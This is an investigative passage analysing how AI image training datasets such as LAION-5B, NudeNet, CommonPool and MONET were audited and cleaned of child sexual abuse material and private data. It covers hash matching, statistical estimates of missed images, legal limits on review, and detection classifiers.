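LAION responded at first, in part, that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images". This is accurate, but it is less clear whether distributing links to child abuse images is legal. In 2021, Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, wrote in the group's public chat that he guessed it could be illegal, and that LAION had tried to remove such links but could not guarantee that all were gone. 404 Media found no clear answer in US law.

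The defence doesn't help people who use the dataset, because training an image generator requires a developer to download the linked pictures to their own disks. The report concluded that anyone who downloaded the dataset's images, even in late 2023, would possess thousands of illegal ones. Someone who downloaded only images with low unsafe scores would presumably have fewer, though the search doesn't show how many fewer.

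Thiel was less certain about the legal consequences for such a developer. He told Hendrix that laws against possession usually concern something more deliberate than having a thousand images among almost six billion, and he thought nobody was quite sure how those laws would apply.

LAION's figure of 0.000017% is a lower limit, though it is used to support another common objection, that the problem is minute. It divides the confirmed images by the whole dataset, which treats every unchecked image as harmless, but Thiel describes scanning hundreds of thousands of images, not billions. If the team checked a million links and all 1,008 confirmed images came from those, the rate would be about one in a thousand. That rate wouldn't apply to the whole dataset either, because the team deliberately searched the worst part. LAION's figure also provides little information about the filter.

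Even if the fraction were exactly right, it would not measure the harm. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, told 404 Media that removing images from any one place, including a dataset, matters to an abused child whose images have circulated. A person whose picture appears eight times in LAION-5B is no better off because the dataset also contains billions of unrelated pictures.

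The count almost entirely leaves out a separate problem, intimate images published without consent. According to Courthouse News, the report says these are "essentially certain" to be present in web-scale datasets. Thiel's team found many such pictures of people whose age nobody could determine. If the person is an adult, the picture isn't CSAM, but it probably shouldn't be in a training dataset.

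### Who may look

The audit used indirect methods largely because of the law. In the United States, viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM is a federal crime, and most research institutions may not view it even to verify a match. Online services must report apparent CSAM they learn of to NCMEC, but they have no duty to look for it. A company that never checks its training data therefore has nothing to report. Marcus Rogers, a digital forensics researcher at Purdue University, told 404 Media that companies "just don't want to know".

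Rogers and a colleague at Purdue can handle such material because local police have deputised them. They work in a secured law-enforcement facility with cameras and its own protected network. Bryce Westlake, another American researcher, sends some verification work to Canada, where the law makes exceptions for research. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service that allows it to search for, view and keep abuse images for its work.

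These restrictions limit what an audit can measure. Auditors usually estimate what a filter missed by reading a random sample of what it passed, as someone could do with C4. Thiel's team could not do this with suspected CSAM and had to rely on the available tools and outside reviewers. Other researchers can't easily repeat the work either. Publishing the list of confirmed links would let them check the result, but the list would also be a directory of abuse images for anyone else who read it.

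So this audit depends more on trust in the organisations involved than the audits of C4 do. That trust seems well placed, since the Canadian centre had no stake in the outcome for LAION and confirmed the images by looking at them. But this reliance means that few groups can perform such an audit, and those that can need the cooperation of a handful of child-protection organisations.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

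Britain has created a legal route for authorised testers, though mainly to test models. Companies could not safely check whether a model could produce CSAM, because a successful test creates an illegal image. In November 2025 the government proposed to let "authorised testers" run these checks. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the testers would include technology companies and child-safety charities.

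Under the proposal described in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Secretary or another Secretary of State would make regulations giving authorised people a defence against specified offences. The regulations could set conditions and fees, and make breaching the conditions an offence. Parliament would have to approve the regulations first.

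The proposed defence covered testing whether someone had made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether it could be used that way. Searching a dataset for existing abuse images is a different activity, though one could argue that a training dataset facilitates the creation of such images. The memorandum's examples are AI models and image generators. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published after the bill became law, likewise describes a power to let organisations possess image generators for purposes such as testing.

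The law received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, but that did not bring the defence into force. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, most provisions start on dates that ministers set by regulation. The law firm DWF wrote in July, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), that only certain provisions had come into force on June 29. A tester also needs the separate regulations and an authorisation, so the new law alone does not permit a university team to open a suspected image in a model's output or a dataset.

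US Senator John Cornyn introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in July 2025. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish a voluntary framework for AI developers and data collectors on finding, removing and reporting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training datasets. According to Cornyn, it would also support research into new detection methods and give limited liability protection to AI companies that follow the recommended practices.

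This could remove one reason for companies not to look. It would do less about unknown images, since Cornyn describes the practices as screening for known CSAM. Outside auditors might not benefit, because the liability protection is for AI companies. The bill had not become law by the summer of 2026, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us listed its latest action as referral to a Senate committee. A selective list of AI legislation that the law firm Steptoe (2026) updated in August included only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That act concerns publishing intimate images without consent and does not require anyone to screen training data.

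## How LAION-5B was cleaned, and what the cleaning proves

LAION took LAION-5B offline on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published Thiel's report, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. In between, it compared the dataset with fingerprints of known abuse images and removed the 2,236 links that matched. LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM, but its own records suggest there were more.

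### The takedown and the dispute over notice

LAION withdrew all of its public datasets, including the older LAION-400M. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), LAION first described this as part of "regular maintenance procedures", without mentioning the study, and planned to restore the datasets in the second half of January. In a statement it dated December 19, LAION did mention the study and said, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that CSAM data had to be deleted immediately under the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's GDPR.

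When LAION released the cleaned version, it complained that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg, not Stanford, and only a day before publication. It argued that people who find a security problem should tell the responsible organisation first, to give it time to act, and that Stanford had known about this one for weeks or months. The dates fit LAION's account. Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) appeared at noon UTC on December 20, so a reporter could well have asked LAION for comment the day before. Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images* says LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report, but that copy could have come from a journalist.

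Stanford appears not to have answered the complaint publicly. Thiel had told Hendrix that the outside party who brought his team the first suspicious links had been unable to get anyone to act on them. This might explain why the team did not go to LAION first, although Thiel did not give it as a reason. The team did report the links to child-protection organisations, and the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote at publication that the images were being removed from their sources.

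LAION's complaint seems at least partly fair. LAION took the dataset down within about a day of hearing of the problem, so an earlier warning would probably have stopped new downloads from LAION weeks sooner. But a warning would not have affected the copies people already had, and it might have led LAION to hurriedly delete only the illegal links, which would have let anyone with an old copy identify them.

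### Matching 16.2 million fingerprints

LAION could do the matching without opening a link because it already had cryptographic hashes of its images. In early 2023, a study by Nicholas Carlini and other researchers had shown how someone could tamper with a dataset of links by changing the images behind them. LAION then computed the hashes so that users could detect a swapped file. A year later, it compared them with hashes held by child-protection organisations.

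Between February and April 2024, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation supplied lists totaling 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied a much shorter list from Stanford's work.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
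| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, so 625 of the matches were repeats of links that another list had already matched.

The Canadian list produced about 81 matches per million hashes and the British one about 8. LAION does not explain the tenfold difference. The two organisations may collect images from different parts of the web, or record different numbers of copies of the same picture. The choice of list greatly affected how much LAION found. When it withdrew the dataset, LAION was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, whose first list, of 1.5 million hashes, matched only 11 links. A broader version, which included grids of several pictures, added six, and a list of web addresses added one. If LAION had stopped there, it could truthfully have said that it had checked the dataset against more than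 two million hashes and found 18 problems.

The Canadian matches also partly confirm Thiel's finding. Thiel's team started with the images that looked most suspicious, whereas LAION compared the Canadian list with the whole dataset and still found more than a thousand matching links. No one looked at the images during this comparison, so a few matches may come from errors in the lists.

Such a comparison requires neither a new classifier nor human reviewers, and LAION now recommends it to anyone who builds a dataset from the web. LAION was also worried that about a thousand links to well-known abuse images still worked more than a year after it assembled the dataset.

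### Two versions without the matched links

After deleting the matches, LAION produced two versions of Re-LAION-5B. Both also leave out many images that matched no list but had a high p_unsafe score from LAION's classifier.

| Version | Also removed | Links removed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Images scoring above 0.95 whose text contained suspicious keywords | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Research-safe | All images scoring above 0.45 | 176 million (3.0%) |

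Child-protection organisations recommended the keywords for the first version. For the second, LAION chose a cutoff of 0.45 because visual inspection of earlier snapshots suggested that this would remove most sexual images.

An unknown abuse image that scores 0.99 but has a bland caption would stay in the research version, because the caption would not trigger the text filter, but it would be removed from the research-safe version. The research-safe version therefore largely fixes the original dataset's handling failure, and it removes almost exactly as many images as LAION had flagged in 2022.

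How many unknown abuse images this filtering removes depends on how LAION's classifier scores them. Thiel's finds can't show how abuse images score in general, because the search started with high-scoring images. LAION's matching against the Canadian list is better evidence, since the list covers images regardless of their scores. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99 and that the lowest scored 0.95. If unknown abuse images score like known ones, the filtering has removed nearly all of them from the research-safe version too. That assumption is reasonable for explicit images but weaker for those that look less like the adult pornography the classifier was mostly trained on.

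The reported minimum score of 0.95 is hard to reconcile with another entry in LAION's record, which says that on February 20, 2024, Thiel told LAION that most of the detected images scored above 0.95 and supplied hashes for 92 that scored lower. If any of those hashes matched a link, 0.95 was not the lowest score. If none did, exact matching missed 92 suspected images that Stanford had already located, and the 0.95 threshold would have missed them too. LAION does not say which happened. Some of the 92 may have scored below 0.45, and those could be in both versions.

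LAION had another reason to delete so many harmless links. Thiel explained to Hendrix in December 2023 that public datasets usually sit in systems that record every change. Deleting only a few thousand links would leave a public record of exactly those links, creating a directory of abuse images. Thiel had begun the project hoping to find and remove the images, but this problem changed his mind. He told 404 Media that the datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", with perhaps a few copies kept for research.

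LAION's solution was to hide the illegal links among the harmless ones. Of the 65 million links missing from the research version, 2,236 matched a hash list, or about one in 29,000. Someone who holds an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete whatever is missing from the new one, without learning which links led to abuse images. The price is about 1% of the dataset, which is small for a collection this large. (Anyone who has downloaded the pictures must delete those files as well.)

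LAION gives the new total as 5,526,641,167 pairs, roughly 320 million fewer than the 5.85 billion usually quoted for the original. Neither 65 million nor 176 million accounts for the difference. LAION may also have dropped links for which it had no image hash, but it does not say so.

To download either version, a user must state an affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION strongly advises against using it in industry, although the licence permits this.

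### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION says that in July 2024 the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation knew of at most 2,236 links in the original LAION-5B that could lead to CSAM. Jenia Jitsev, LAION's scientific lead, similarly limited the cleaning to links known to those partners in a post quoted in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION also makes a broader claim, that 2,236 is the upper limit for all suspected CSAM in the original dataset, and writes that this "clearly refutes" estimates of many thousands.

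The broad claim does not follow, because LAION matched only hashes, which cannot give an upper limit on images nobody has catalogued.

Even the careful claim fails, because exact matching misses resized or recompressed copies of known images. LAION computed its hashes in early 2023, about a year after it finished collecting the images. It says the hashes cover all the original images but doesn't say whether it had kept those images or downloaded them again. If it downloaded them again, it could not have hashed any that had since gone offline.

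Stanford's list suggests how much exact matching missed. Its 3,114 hashes matched 1,714 links, so at least 1,400 hashes matched nothing. LAION does not explain where the hashes came from, but their number is close to the 3,226 suspected entries in Thiel's report, all found in LAION-5B. If the hashes belong to those entries, nearly all of them should have matched, and exact matching would have missed about 45% of the suspected images already found. A likely cause is that many files had changed between the two sets of downloads.

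The Canadian and British lists matched at most 1,147 different links, and adding Stanford's list raised the total to 2,236. Without Stanford's list, LAION could have used the same argument to call 1,147 the upper bound, which would have been about 1,100 too low. A fourth list might well have matched more links, so 2,236 may also be too low.

LAION also argues that the true number is probably well below 2,236. Stanford's team confirmed 1,008 working links, so LAION infers that the other 1,228 are very likely dead. This assumes that Stanford checked all 2,236 links and that the Canadian centre confirmed every image still online. But according to The Register, Stanford examined about 32 million entries, roughly 0.5% of the dataset.

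The 1,228 links fall into two groups, assuming that Stanford's 1,714 matches include all 1,008 confirmed links.

| Unconfirmed links | Number | Why nobody had confirmed them |
|---|---|---|
| Matched Stanford's hashes | 706 | Dead, of uncertain age, a false match, or never reviewed |
| Matched only the other lists | 522 | Stanford had probably never checked them |

Many of the 706 links may be dead, but we can infer almost nothing from the lack of confirmation for the 522. If 30% of those 522 links were dead, like the addresses Stanford tried, around 365 still worked in late 2023. The real number may be lower, since abuse images probably disappear faster than other pictures, but it is unlikely to be zero.

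The dead links still matter when judging what the early image generators were trained on, because their developers may have downloaded the images before the links stopped working.

LAION's figure is the number of links that matched three particular lists. Some of those links may not lead to CSAM, and the figure leaves out other links that do, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the CSAM in LAION-5B.

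### Estimating what the lists missed

To estimate how many fish live in a pond without counting them all, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of the same kind of thing.

If one list contains n₁ items, the other contains n₂, and m items are on both, the estimated total N is

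N = n₁ × n₂ / m

LAION matched 1,714 links with Stanford's hashes and 1,129 with the Canadian ones. It does not report how many links were on both lists, but the total of 625 repeats is a close approximation. (The exact overlap is between 607 and 625, depending on how many of the 18 British matches were also on the other lists.) Stanford's list thus contained about 55% of the Canadian matches. If it also contained 55% of all the links that such lists could match, the total is

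1,714 × 1,129 / 625 ≈ 3,100

That would leave about 860 matchable links that LAION's three lists missed. The figure is only an illustration, because the method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a link's chance of being on the other and that both lists contain only abuse images, and neither assumption is safe here.

The lists are probably not independent. Stanford sent suspected links to the Canadian centre in 2023, and the centre may have added some of them to its own list before giving LAION its hashes in March 2024. Both lists also tend to include widely circulated images. Either effect makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate too low. If 200 of the shared links were on the Canadian list only because Stanford had reported them, the independent part of that list would be 929 links, 425 of them shared, and the estimate would rise to about 3,750.

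Unconfirmed items, by contrast, can make the estimate too high. Stanford's 1,714 matches far exceed the 1,008 confirmed links and may include pictures of adults. Such pictures lengthen Stanford's list but are unlikely to appear on the Canadian one. If 400 of the matches were not CSAM and none of those 400 was on the Canadian list, the estimate would fall to about 2,400, and the number of actual abuse links that LAION removed would fall to roughly 1,800.

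The result is less certain than the size of the lists suggests, because some pictures are repeated. A hash list matches either all identical copies of a file or none of them. MediaPost reports 88 links to 43 pictures, so if the copies are identical files, those links provide about as much information as 43 independent links.

This kind of estimate also leaves out every image that had no chance of being on either list, such as a newly made picture that LAION's classifier scored as harmless, so 3,100 is not an upper bound either. The estimate does show that LAION's data are quite compatible with a total well above 2,236, and that LAION had no basis for ruling out Thiel's guess of two to five times what the team had found.

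### Children's private photos

The next outside finding concerned lawful pictures, which hash lists don't cover. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION-5B contained links to 170 identifiable photos of Brazilian children. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported 190 photos of Australian children. They showed births, birthday parties, preschool activities and school swimming events. In many cases the caption, the web address or information embedded in the file made the child easy to trace. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool.

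Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 images. It does not claim to have picked them at random, so the 360 photos it found can't be used to estimate the total in the whole dataset. But because the review was so small and covered only two countries, it is very unlikely to have found more than a tiny share of such photos.

Many of the photos of children had been more or less private and did not turn up in online searches. Some had been on family blogs for years, and one came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results. A stranger can work out who the child is, but a safety filter has no basis for flagging photos like these because nothing in the picture itself is objectionable.

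Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links. LAION wrote that it could confirm private information in only some of them, but it removed every link that matched. In September, Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the photos it had reported were gone from the new dataset and counted 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in them. (The two organisations were counting different things, since a photo can show several children and have several links.)

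LAION also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photos off the internet, and that this was the most effective protection against misuse. A photo left online can indeed end up in the next crawl, but parents can't act on a link they don't know about, and schools or hired photographers had uploaded some of the pictures. Human Rights Watch wants governments to prohibit the scraping of children's personal data into AI systems, which would shift the responsibility to the people collecting the data.

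Human Rights Watch calls the removal proof that developers can take children's personal data out of a training dataset, but it proves this only for links that someone has reported. LAION could compare 16.2 million hashes with the whole dataset automatically, but somebody had to look at the family photos and read their captions. Neither version of Re-LAION-5B excludes ordinary pictures of children, so both almost certainly still contain pictures of other identifiable children.

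### Old copies and old models

LAION urged everyone who held the original dataset to switch to Re-LAION-5B, but it can't make them. Holders of an old copy have to learn of the problem, run the comparison and delete the files themselves. Nobody appears to have counted how many have done this. The datasets that developers have since built from Re-LAION-5B benefit directly from the cleaning.

Research on the withdrawn datasets has continued. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasound scans, which people often share online without considering what is printed on them. The researchers searched for images with similar CLIP embeddings and detected thousands of pieces of private information, such as names and places. The study appeared in October 2025, almost two years after LAION had withdrawn the dataset. It put an old copy to good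 use, and such studies would be impossible if every copy disappeared.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix in 2023 that most of the harm came from these models, and that people had probably built thousands of others from one, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stanford's report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 wherever feasible, unless their developers had added safety measures. At the end of December 2023, Thiel knew of no platform that had removed any of these models.

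O'Brien (2024), in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, reported that Runway had taken an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion off Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images.

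Withdrawing a model from one site makes it harder to find but does not affect copies on people's own computers. Anyone who downloaded the old Stable Diffusion before August 2024 can still run it in 2026 and train new models from it.

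## What checks of other image datasets found

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found hundreds of abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset much smaller than LAION-5B. The same year, academic researchers found passports, credit cards and unblurred faces in CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B. Amazon sent more than a million reports of suspected abuse images in its own training data, but it has not disclosed enough for anyone to tell how many were real.

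### Abuse images in a dataset for nudity detectors

NudeNet contains more than 700,000 pictures taken from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to train nudity classifiers, and developers of other datasets use such classifiers to filter out sexual images. The AI Incident Database's *NudeNet* dates the discovery of abuse images in the dataset to October 24, 2025.

In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reports using image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The total is a minimum because the centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it. The count is also broader than the 1,008 confirmed links in LAION-5B because it includes suspected images and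 some "other harmful and abusive material".

About one NudeNet image in 1,000 was on the centre's list of finds, compared with one confirmed link in 5.8 million for LAION-5B. Much of this gap reflects the datasets' different purposes. A collection for training nudity detectors needs many sexual pictures, whereas LAION's classifier flagged only 3% of its images, or 175 million. Dividing the 2,236 links that LAION removed by the number of flagged images still gives a rate of only one in 78,000. Better detection probably explains part of the remaining difference. NudeNet holds the pictures themselves, so dead links didn't prevent the centre from checking any of them, and its staff could legally look at what they found.

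The centre mentions no filter in its announcement that should have caught these images. Its director of technology, Lloyd Richardson, blames a lack of due diligence and calls the problem "largely preventable". The images therefore seem to have been in NudeNet because nobody checked for them, rather than because a filter failed. Hash matching would have caught at least those already on a hash list when the dataset came out.

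A file-sharing site for researchers had offered the NudeNet dataset since June 2019. The centre sent the site a removal notice, and the images are no longer available there. The centre reports no response from the dataset's maker. NudeNet contained the images themselves rather than links to them, so anyone who downloaded it in those six years received the abuse images.

The centre also found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. Researchers who relied on the classifier may never have handled the pictures, and would have had little reason to ask what was in them. The centre wants university ethics boards to ask about the source of training data before they approve a project.

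### Identity documents and faces in CommonPool

In April 2023, the DataComp research project released CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image links with captions. Its developers took the links from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and discarded images and text that their detectors flagged as unsafe for work. To protect privacy, they also ran a face detector over the images. The download script blurs every detected face unless the user turns blurring off.

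In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined what these measures had missed. In April 2025 they downloaded CommonPool's small version, a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. About 21% of the images were no longer available. The researchers used text-recognition software to extract text from the remaining images, then searched it and the captions using keywords and Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio often mistook random digits for account numbers, so they inspected the flagged samples by hand before counting any.

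They found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. Some of the documents belonged to children. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

The audit's most careful count is of résumés and cover letters.

| Stage | Samples |
|---|---|
| Text in the image matched a résumé-related keyword | 3,770 |
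| Image downloaded successfully | 3,634 |
| Legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matched a real person's online presence on at least three details | 168 |

The sample was a random thousandth of the dataset, so 168 résumés in it correspond to about 168,000 in the full dataset. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000 and emphasize the lower figure. The estimate counts only résumés of people they could trace. If all 805 documents were genuine, the total would be about 800,000. The search was mainly in English, so it will have missed many résumés in other languages. Thiel's team could not make a similar estimate for LAION-5B because its search was not random.

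Hong and colleagues estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million images of real people. That estimate is roughly consistent with the developers' own test, in which the detector had 90.5% recall and so missed 9.5% of faces. If it missed the same share of images, 100 million misses would imply about 1.06 billion images with faces, or 8% of the dataset, which is plausible. Amazon's commercial detector had 93.75% recall in the same test and would still have missed about 66 million images.

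A small manual check suggests that the face detector performed slightly worse. Hong and colleagues collected 142 samples that linked a person's full name with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of the 139 that showed faces, the detector marked faces in 119 and missed the other 20 (14%). With so few images, the true miss rate for samples like these could be from about 10% to 21%.

Blurring also leaves the caption untouched, and many captions name the person in the picture. The dataset includes the position of every detected face because the download script needs it to blur the faces. Anyone who wants to extract the faces can use the same positions.

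CommonPool's developers had warned in its documentation that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. They intended it for academic research, but its licence, like LAION-5B's, allows commercial use. The developers do not appear to have replied to the audit. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including the smaller subsets, 2.2 million times.

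One of the social security numbers was in a military document that an account in the person's name had posted on social media. CommonPool linked to a copy that the person may not have known about, on another site. Deleting the original post would not have removed that copy, so taking personal pictures offline, as LAION argues people should do to protect themselves, might not have helped.

Hong and colleagues did not search for CSAM, so their audit does not show whether CommonPool contains any. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B and came out eight months before Thiel's report, so it may well contain some of the links that LAION later removed, unless the filter for sexual images caught them.

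### A million reports from Amazon

Amazon's case differs from the others because the company was screening data for its own models. It chose the data, the tool and the threshold, and decided what to disclose. Nobody outside the company has examined the data.

In 2025 Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, most of the 1.5 million AI-related reports counted in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). According to Bloomberg's investigation, which also appeared as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon said it had compared training data with hashes of known abuse images of real victims and removed the matches before training. About 99.97% of the reports came from "non-proprietary" data, which Amazon had obtained from external sources.

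Amazon said that it had deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives", so its matches do not prove that scraped data contains abuse images on a vast scale. Exact hashes have no such threshold, so Amazon must have used perceptual hashes. A looser threshold catches more altered copies of abuse images but also more unrelated pictures.

If Amazon scanned ten billion images and wrongly matched one in 10,000, it would file a million false reports even if the data contained no CSAM. If only half of 1.1 million reports were false, the other 550,000 would be true. Amazon has published neither the number of images it scanned nor the share of false matches, so either case is possible.

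A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, where a false match removes only one picture, but much less suitable for reports that an organisation has to act on. Amazon could have removed everything above the loose threshold and marked the closest matches in its reports, so that NCMEC could check those first.

NCMEC could not sort the reports itself. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn relays NCMEC's complaint that the reports included neither the suspected file nor its hash. Without these, NCMEC could not confirm a match, trace the website or help the police find a child. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned of the false positives only in late January 2026, after receiving the reports for a year. Amazon replied that it lacked these details because of how it sourced the data. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in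 its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would not contain enough information to act on.

The lack of detail also misled the public. NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies tick for AI-made abuse images, attempts to create them, and real photographs in training data. When the New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025, it described a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports and said none concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn at first took all 380,000 to be known abuse images, then added in an update that many were apparently not CSAM.

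Reports from companies other than Amazon are probably better evidence that scraped data contains CSAM, although there are far fewer of them. NCMEC counted more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in AI training data in 2025, excluding Amazon's. That count seems inconsistent with a Bloomberg story from two months earlier, in which an NCMEC official said that other companies had sent only "a handful". Neither source explains the difference. The official also said that those reports, unlike Amazon's, included details that NCMEC could pass on to the police.

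Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported potential CSAM in training data. Meta said it also searches for CSAM but didn't say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it searches and had reported none from its training data. Outsiders can't compare these answers, because a company might find little if its data is clean, if it scans only part of the data, or if it uses a strict threshold.

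### MONET's filters and its clean result

Some developers now combine several checks before they release a dataset. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 103.8 million captioned images for training image generators. The team started with 2.9 billion image-caption pairs from existing open datasets and kept mostly large, attractive pictures. They then applied three safety steps to the remaining 121.1 million.

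The researchers first dropped every image from LAION's English set that was missing from the research-safe version of Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned release. This removed 1.29 million images. They then ran three classifiers for sexual and other unsafe images, two public and one internal, and deleted every image that any of them flagged, which removed another 1.19 million. Finally, they took a small set of unsafe images, looked up the 100 nearest neighbours of each in the remaining data, and found nothing harmful when they inspected these by eye.

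MONET's second step avoids the mistake LAION made in 2022, when it deleted sexual images only if it recognised a child in them. The developers deleted every image that at least one of the three classifiers flagged, so nobody had to judge anyone's age. Requiring only one flag also raises recall, unless all three classifiers miss the same images. The step removed few harmless images, since the classifiers together removed only about 1% of the images they checked.

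The first step, the restriction to Re-LAION, protects only part of the dataset. About 46 million of MONET's final images come from LAION, but another 44 million come from other collections of real pictures, including 18.5 million from COYO, which also comes from Common Crawl. Only the first of the three steps uses hash lists of known abuse images, and it doesn't apply to COYO. A picture that LAION deleted could therefore return through a COYO link to another copy, and only the classifiers could catch it.

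The neighbour search is a useful check on those classifiers because it should have found some pictures resembling the seeds if the classifiers had systematically missed them. It also uses DINOv2, an embedding model from Meta, instead of the CLIP embeddings that LAION's filters used, so it may not miss the same images as CLIP. In the LAION audit, a similar search found one known abuse image for every 22 live neighbours, which shows how much such a search can find when a dataset contains this material.

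But the clean result is weak evidence about images unlike the seeds. The paper describes the seed set as small but doesn't give its size. With 50 seeds, the developers would have looked at no more than 5,000 images, or 0.004% of the dataset. Even if a random sample of 5,000 were clean, the 118.6 million images that remained at that stage could still contain about 70,000 unsafe ones, and the neighbours were not a random sample. Stanford's team had started from confirmed abuse images. A search that starts from ordinary pornography may miss abuse images that are not explicit.

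Aubin and colleagues built MONET and also checked it themselves. They acknowledge that no set of filters can guarantee perfect coverage, and they have published the embeddings and search indexes so that outsiders can repeat the search with their own seeds.

### Recognising images that are on no hash list

Auditors need a classifier to find new child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images. Only a few such classifiers exist, and their makers had published little about how well they work until November 16, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) released a model card for its new CSAM classifier. A model card describes a model's training, performance and limits.

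NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on restricted material from past cases. The classifier estimates whether an image is CSAM and gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. OpenAI offers it free, but ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. University teams that are not allowed to view such material would presumably need a partner that is.

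OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also says that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the first result, since the classifier would find about the same amount of abuse in roughly half as many flags. Reviewers at fal, which tested the classifier early, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM.

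Precision would be far below 72% on a dataset like LAION-5B, where abuse images are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. The table applies a hypothetical classifier, with 85% recall and one false alarm per 10,000 harmless images, to the numbers of abuse images that outsiders reported in NudeNet and LAION-5B.

| | NudeNet | LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 700,000 | 5.85 billion |
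| Reported abuse images | 680 | 1,008 |
| Correctly flagged | 578 | 857 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 585,000 |
| Precision | 89% | 0.15% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but in LAION-5B reviewers would have to look at more than 680 flagged images for each abuse image they found, and only a few organisations are allowed to do that work. Running the classifier only on the 3% of images that LAION had flagged would raise its precision on LAION-5B to about 5%, but would miss abuse images with low scores. The real precision on NudeNet would be lower than 89%, because its harmless pictures look more like abuse images than most web images do.

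The model card also shows that recall varies by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught only 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those on the web, an audit using this classifier would miss a larger share of the abuse images of Black children than of other children, and filtering a dataset with it would leave a larger share of them in.

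Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect other classifiers to have similar gaps. The makers of those classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't check. One of these makers is Thorn, whose classifier the Stanford team used to look for unknown images in LAION-5B.

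## How much leftover material affects a trained model

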